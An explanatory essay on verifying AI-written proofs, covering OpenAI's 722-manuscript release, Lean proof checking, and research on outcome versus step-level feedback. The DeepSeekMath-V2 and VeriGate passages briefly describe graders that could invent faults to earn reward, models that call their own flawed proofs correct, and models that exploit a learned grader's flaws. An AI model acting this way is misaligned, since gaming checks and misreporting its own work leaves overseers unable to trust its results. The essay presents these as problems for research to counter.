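A program can test a Lyapunov function however the model found it. A proof has no separate answer to test, so a person or a program has to check its steps. The steps must be written out to be checked, but written steps haven't necessarily been checked.

### 722 manuscripts and a sign error

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, written by one of its unreleased models. The manuscripts are a good test of how people can check so many written proofs. They aren't evidence about direct-answer training, because the model reasons at length before it writes. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computation as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

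*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes an OpenAI release of 372 results from a model that had attempted about 4,000 problems. OpenAI listed 63% of the results as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Only 78 are counterexamples, which are often easier to check than general proofs.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. By October 10, another 14 papers had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Three withdrawals out of 722 isn't an error rate, since nobody could have read all the papers in a day.

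The withdrawn papers wrote out their arguments, but the wrong sign was still there when OpenAI posted them. None of the three came with code for a proof checker, a program that tests every step. About 45% of the 722 manuscripts did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians. OpenAI had warned in its notes that some results without such code might contain errors, according to Chen's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026).

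### How Lean checks a step

The code was written for Lean, a programming language for exact definitions, theorems and proofs. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls the problem it addresses a "trust bottleneck", because no researcher can personally verify every result. Translating a paper into Lean used to take specialists much work. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now do it.

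Here is a small theorem with a two-line proof:

```
example (x y : ℤ) (h : x = -y) : x * x = y * y := by
  rw [h]
  ring
```

The top line is the statement to be proved, that $x\cdot x=y\cdot y$ for whole numbers $x$ and $y$ with $x=-y$. The assumption $x=-y$ is named h. Each line below the top line is a tactic, an instruction that changes what remains to be proved.

| Tactic | What it does | What remains to be proved |
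|---|---|---|
| (start) | | $x\cdot x=y\cdot y$ |
| rw [h] | Uses h to replace $x$ with $-y$ | $(-y)\cdot(-y)=y\cdot y$ |
| ring | Confirms the equation by the rules of algebra | Nothing |

Now suppose the statement contains a sign error and asserts $x\cdot x=-(y\cdot y)$. The replacement still works and leaves $(-y)\cdot(-y)=-(y\cdot y)$. This is false unless $y=0$, so the second tactic can't prove it and Lean rejects the proof. In an ordinary paper, the same error would remain until a reader noticed it.

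Tactics are programs and can have bugs, so each one has to produce a more detailed proof, which a smaller program called the kernel checks at the end. In Lean, this check stops a faulty tactic from making a false theorem pass, though a bug in the kernel could still let one through. According to the Xena post, Lean has had one such bug and may have others. AlphaIntegrator's engine has no second check like the kernel's.

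Running the check can also require a powerful computer. Anthropic used AI to write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that came to 13 million lines. According to the Xena post, the check ran out of memory on an ordinary machine and succeeded only on one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Whether the statement is the right one

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to compare that statement with the theorem in the paper. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is a whole number greater than 2. The Xena post gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. This version is false because $0^3+0^3=0^3$.

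That mistake does little harm, since nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the theorem easier is worse. If the formal version used positive numbers but covered only $n=4$, it would be true and much easier to prove. Lean would accept the proof, and a careless reader might think Lean had confirmed the whole theorem.

Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that came with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main result. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, and some of it was apparently unfinished at release.

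The amount of code that a reader has to understand varies enormously:

| Theorem or conjecture | Lean code needed to see what it states |
|---|---|
| The Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8 | 9 lines, using a definition from Lean's standard library |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of definitions |
| Hodge conjecture (statement only) | More than 10,000 lines |

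The proof of the zeta result, one of the most important in OpenAI's release, is 199 pages long. With Lean, a mathematician who wants to know whether the result is correct can concentrate on nine lines, because experts have already checked the definitions in the standard library, Mathlib.

A system from the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, using definitions that come mostly from an AI-written library. According to the Xena post, no one is known to have carefully checked all of these definitions, and the best evidence that the statement is right is the proof itself. This is reasonable because the theorem lists all the groups of a certain kind, and leaving one out by mistake would usually make it false and therefore impossible to prove.

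As of November, no one had systematically compared the formal statements in OpenAI's release with the papers. The Xena post gives no reason to expect problems. The comparison takes far less work than checking every proof by hand.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The difference between visible and checked steps also matters in training. Answer feedback is based only on the final answer, while step feedback is based on each step, like outcome and process rewards in reinforcement learning. The model writes out its steps in both cases, so neither is direct-answer training.

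Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared answer feedback with step feedback in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They used a 70-billion-parameter model and the GSM8K word problems. For answer feedback, they gave the model five worked examples and had it write 96 solutions to each training problem. They kept the solutions with the right answer, trained the model on them and repeated the process. For step feedback, they trained the model on solutions written by people.

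They also trained graders, language models that estimate whether a solution is correct. One kind learned from final answers and another from people's judgements of each step. In the test, the model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a grader picked one. Human raters then looked for wrong steps in solutions with the right answer.

| Training solutions | Picked by | Wrong answers | Correct answers with a wrong step |
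|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own, with the right answer | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Written by people | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Model's own, with the right answer | Grader trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Written by people | Grader trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Written by people | Grader trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

With a majority vote, the two models gave almost the same number of wrong answers, but the one trained on answers alone made at least one wrong step in reaching nearly a fifth of its correct answers. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The model correctly concluded that he uses 12 masks every two days, but one of its steps was "there are 2 days in a day".

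The 19.8% is a rough estimate. It is 7.9% if a step counts as wrong only when both raters object, and 31.7% if one rater's objection is enough. For the model trained on human solutions, the corresponding range is 4.8% to 18.0%. The ranges overlap, though the gap appears again when a grader picks the solutions.

Answer accuracy can stay the same while the reasoning gets worse. Suppose that out of 100 attempts, 50 are sound, 10 reach the right answer despite a wrong step, and 40 reach a wrong answer. Answer feedback keeps 60 attempts, one in six of which contains a wrong step. Step feedback keeps only the 50 sound ones. Both methods keep only attempts with the right answer, so both teach the model to get answers right, but answer feedback also rewards bad reasoning.

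In mathematics, wrong steps usually lead to wrong answers, which limits the harm from training on answers alone. This also explains why the grader trained on answers, surprisingly, agreed with human step labels more often (85%) than with the answer labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a good step is easier for a grader than working out the answer. When they used this grader instead of the final answer to choose the model's training solutions, the share of correct answers with a wrong step fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. A grader can therefore provide much of the benefit of step feedback without step labels, at least on school problems.

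### What step labels cost and add

A final answer to a GSM8K problem takes one to four tokens, while a worked solution takes hundreds. To train their step grader, Uesato and colleagues had people mark the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels. They discarded about a fifth of the original data because raters disagreed too often or the problems were ambiguous.

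Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected about 80 times as many step labels. Workers at OpenAI's data supplier labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to the competition problems of Hendrycks and colleagues. The researchers avoided some labelling by choosing solutions that had a wrong answer but that the current grader rated highly. In a smaller simulation, this kind of selection made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

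Their grader estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the estimates to score the whole solution. Ten steps at 0.99 give a score of 0.90. If one of them drops to 0.2, the score falls to 0.18, so a single doubtful step is enough to rank a solution low.

The grader picked the highest-scoring solution from as many as 1,860 attempts per problem, and its pick was correct on 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. On 234 questions from recent mathematics and science exams, with 100 attempts each, its pick was correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a grader trained on answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

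The two graders had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer comparison with small models. They labelled the same solutions in three ways, using their large grader in place of people. Labels that located the first mistake worked best at every amount of data. Labels that recorded only whether a solution contained a mistake did worse, and labels based on the final answer did worst.

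Answer feedback accepts some bad reasoning, and it doesn't show where a solution went wrong. In one problem, a fraction equals $\frac25$ and its denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator $x$. This gives $5x=2(3x-7)=6x-14$, so $x=14$. A model that writes $6x-7$ instead of $6x-14$ gets $x=7$. Answer feedback marks the whole solution wrong, including the correct first equation, while step feedback identifies the line with the mistake.

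Uesato and colleagues found little difference in answer accuracy between training with step labels and training with answer labels. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to the amount of data. They argue that a few step labels work about as well as many answer labels, and that step labels have an advantage only when there are many more of them. However, Lightman and colleagues used their graders only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. They also scored the chosen solutions by final answer, so their results don't show how often the reasoning was wrong.

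### Models that grade proofs

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) write in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that feedback on final answers took language models from poor to nearly perfect results within a year on competitions such as AIME, where only the numerical answer counts. But these models still often wrote invalid proofs and accepted obviously flawed ones, so Shao and colleagues trained a grader for proofs.

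Experts scored proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for minor gaps and 0 for fatal errors. The grader had to list the faults in a proof and predict the score. With a predicted score of $s'$ and an expert score of $s$, its reward was

$$1-|s'-s| .$$

Rewarding the grader only for its score is again answer feedback, with the score as the answer and the listed faults as the reasoning. The grader could earn the full reward by scoring a flawed proof correctly while inventing the faults. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second grader to check whether the faults were real and justified the score, and multiplied the first grader's reward by the second's rating. The second grader's average rating of the first's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The first grader's scores were no more accurate than before, so measuring score accuracy alone would have missed the improvement.

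They then trained a model to write a proof and grade it. The proof counted for 76% of the reward and the self-assessment for 24%. A model that wrote a worthless proof earned 0.24 if it graded the proof as worthless and described its faults accurately, and nothing if it called the proof perfect. Without such training, the model tended to call its proofs correct even when the separate grader easily found mistakes.

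The need for experts also shrank. In the last two rounds of training, the graders labelled new proofs themselves, analysing each proof many times and voting on whether the reported faults were real.

For the hardest problems, the model started with 64 proofs and 64 checks of each. It then revised the best proofs until one passed all 64 checks, for at most 16 rounds. Human experts graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition on which the best human score was 90.

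Passing 64 checks is weaker evidence than it sounds because the same model made all of them and could miss the same mistake every time. *VeriGate* (2026) also warns that a model trained against a learned grader can learn to exploit the grader's flaws without reasoning any better. Learning to judge solutions still seems useful, since *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that models got better at solving problems after training only to judge their own answers.

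### Step feedback from Lean

A program that checks steps can avoid some of these problems. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) contrasts such programs, which check a step directly and need no step labels, with learned graders, which need step labels and predict whether a step is correct. Lean is one such program for proofs.

In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) used Lean to train two models with 7 billion parameters. If Lean accepts a proof, every tactic gets the full reward. Otherwise, the tactics before the first error get one fixed value, and the failed tactic and everything after it get another. In the example with the sign error, the model would get credit for replacing $x$ with $-y$ but not for the algebra that failed.

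They tested the models on MiniF2F, which consists mainly of competition problems, and ProofNet, which covers undergraduate mathematics. These are the shares of theorems proved within 64 attempts:

| Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean | MiniF2F | 56.7% | 59.2% |
| STP-Lean | ProofNet | 19.1% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 with STP | MiniF2F | 57.2% | 57.8% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 with STP | ProofNet | 17.7% | 18.5% |

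The gains are small, and one score didn't improve. The table also compares each model with its starting point, so part of the gain may come from the extra training. However, Kim and Yun report that feedback on steps worked better than feedback on whole proofs in most of their settings.

One likely reason for the small gains is that Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Feedback on the whole proof therefore never rewards bad reasoning, and step feedback can only help the model see where a failed proof went wrong. Even there, Lean shows whether a step is valid but not whether it brings the proof closer to completion. The people who labelled steps for Lightman and colleagues could also mark a valid step as a poor suggestion.
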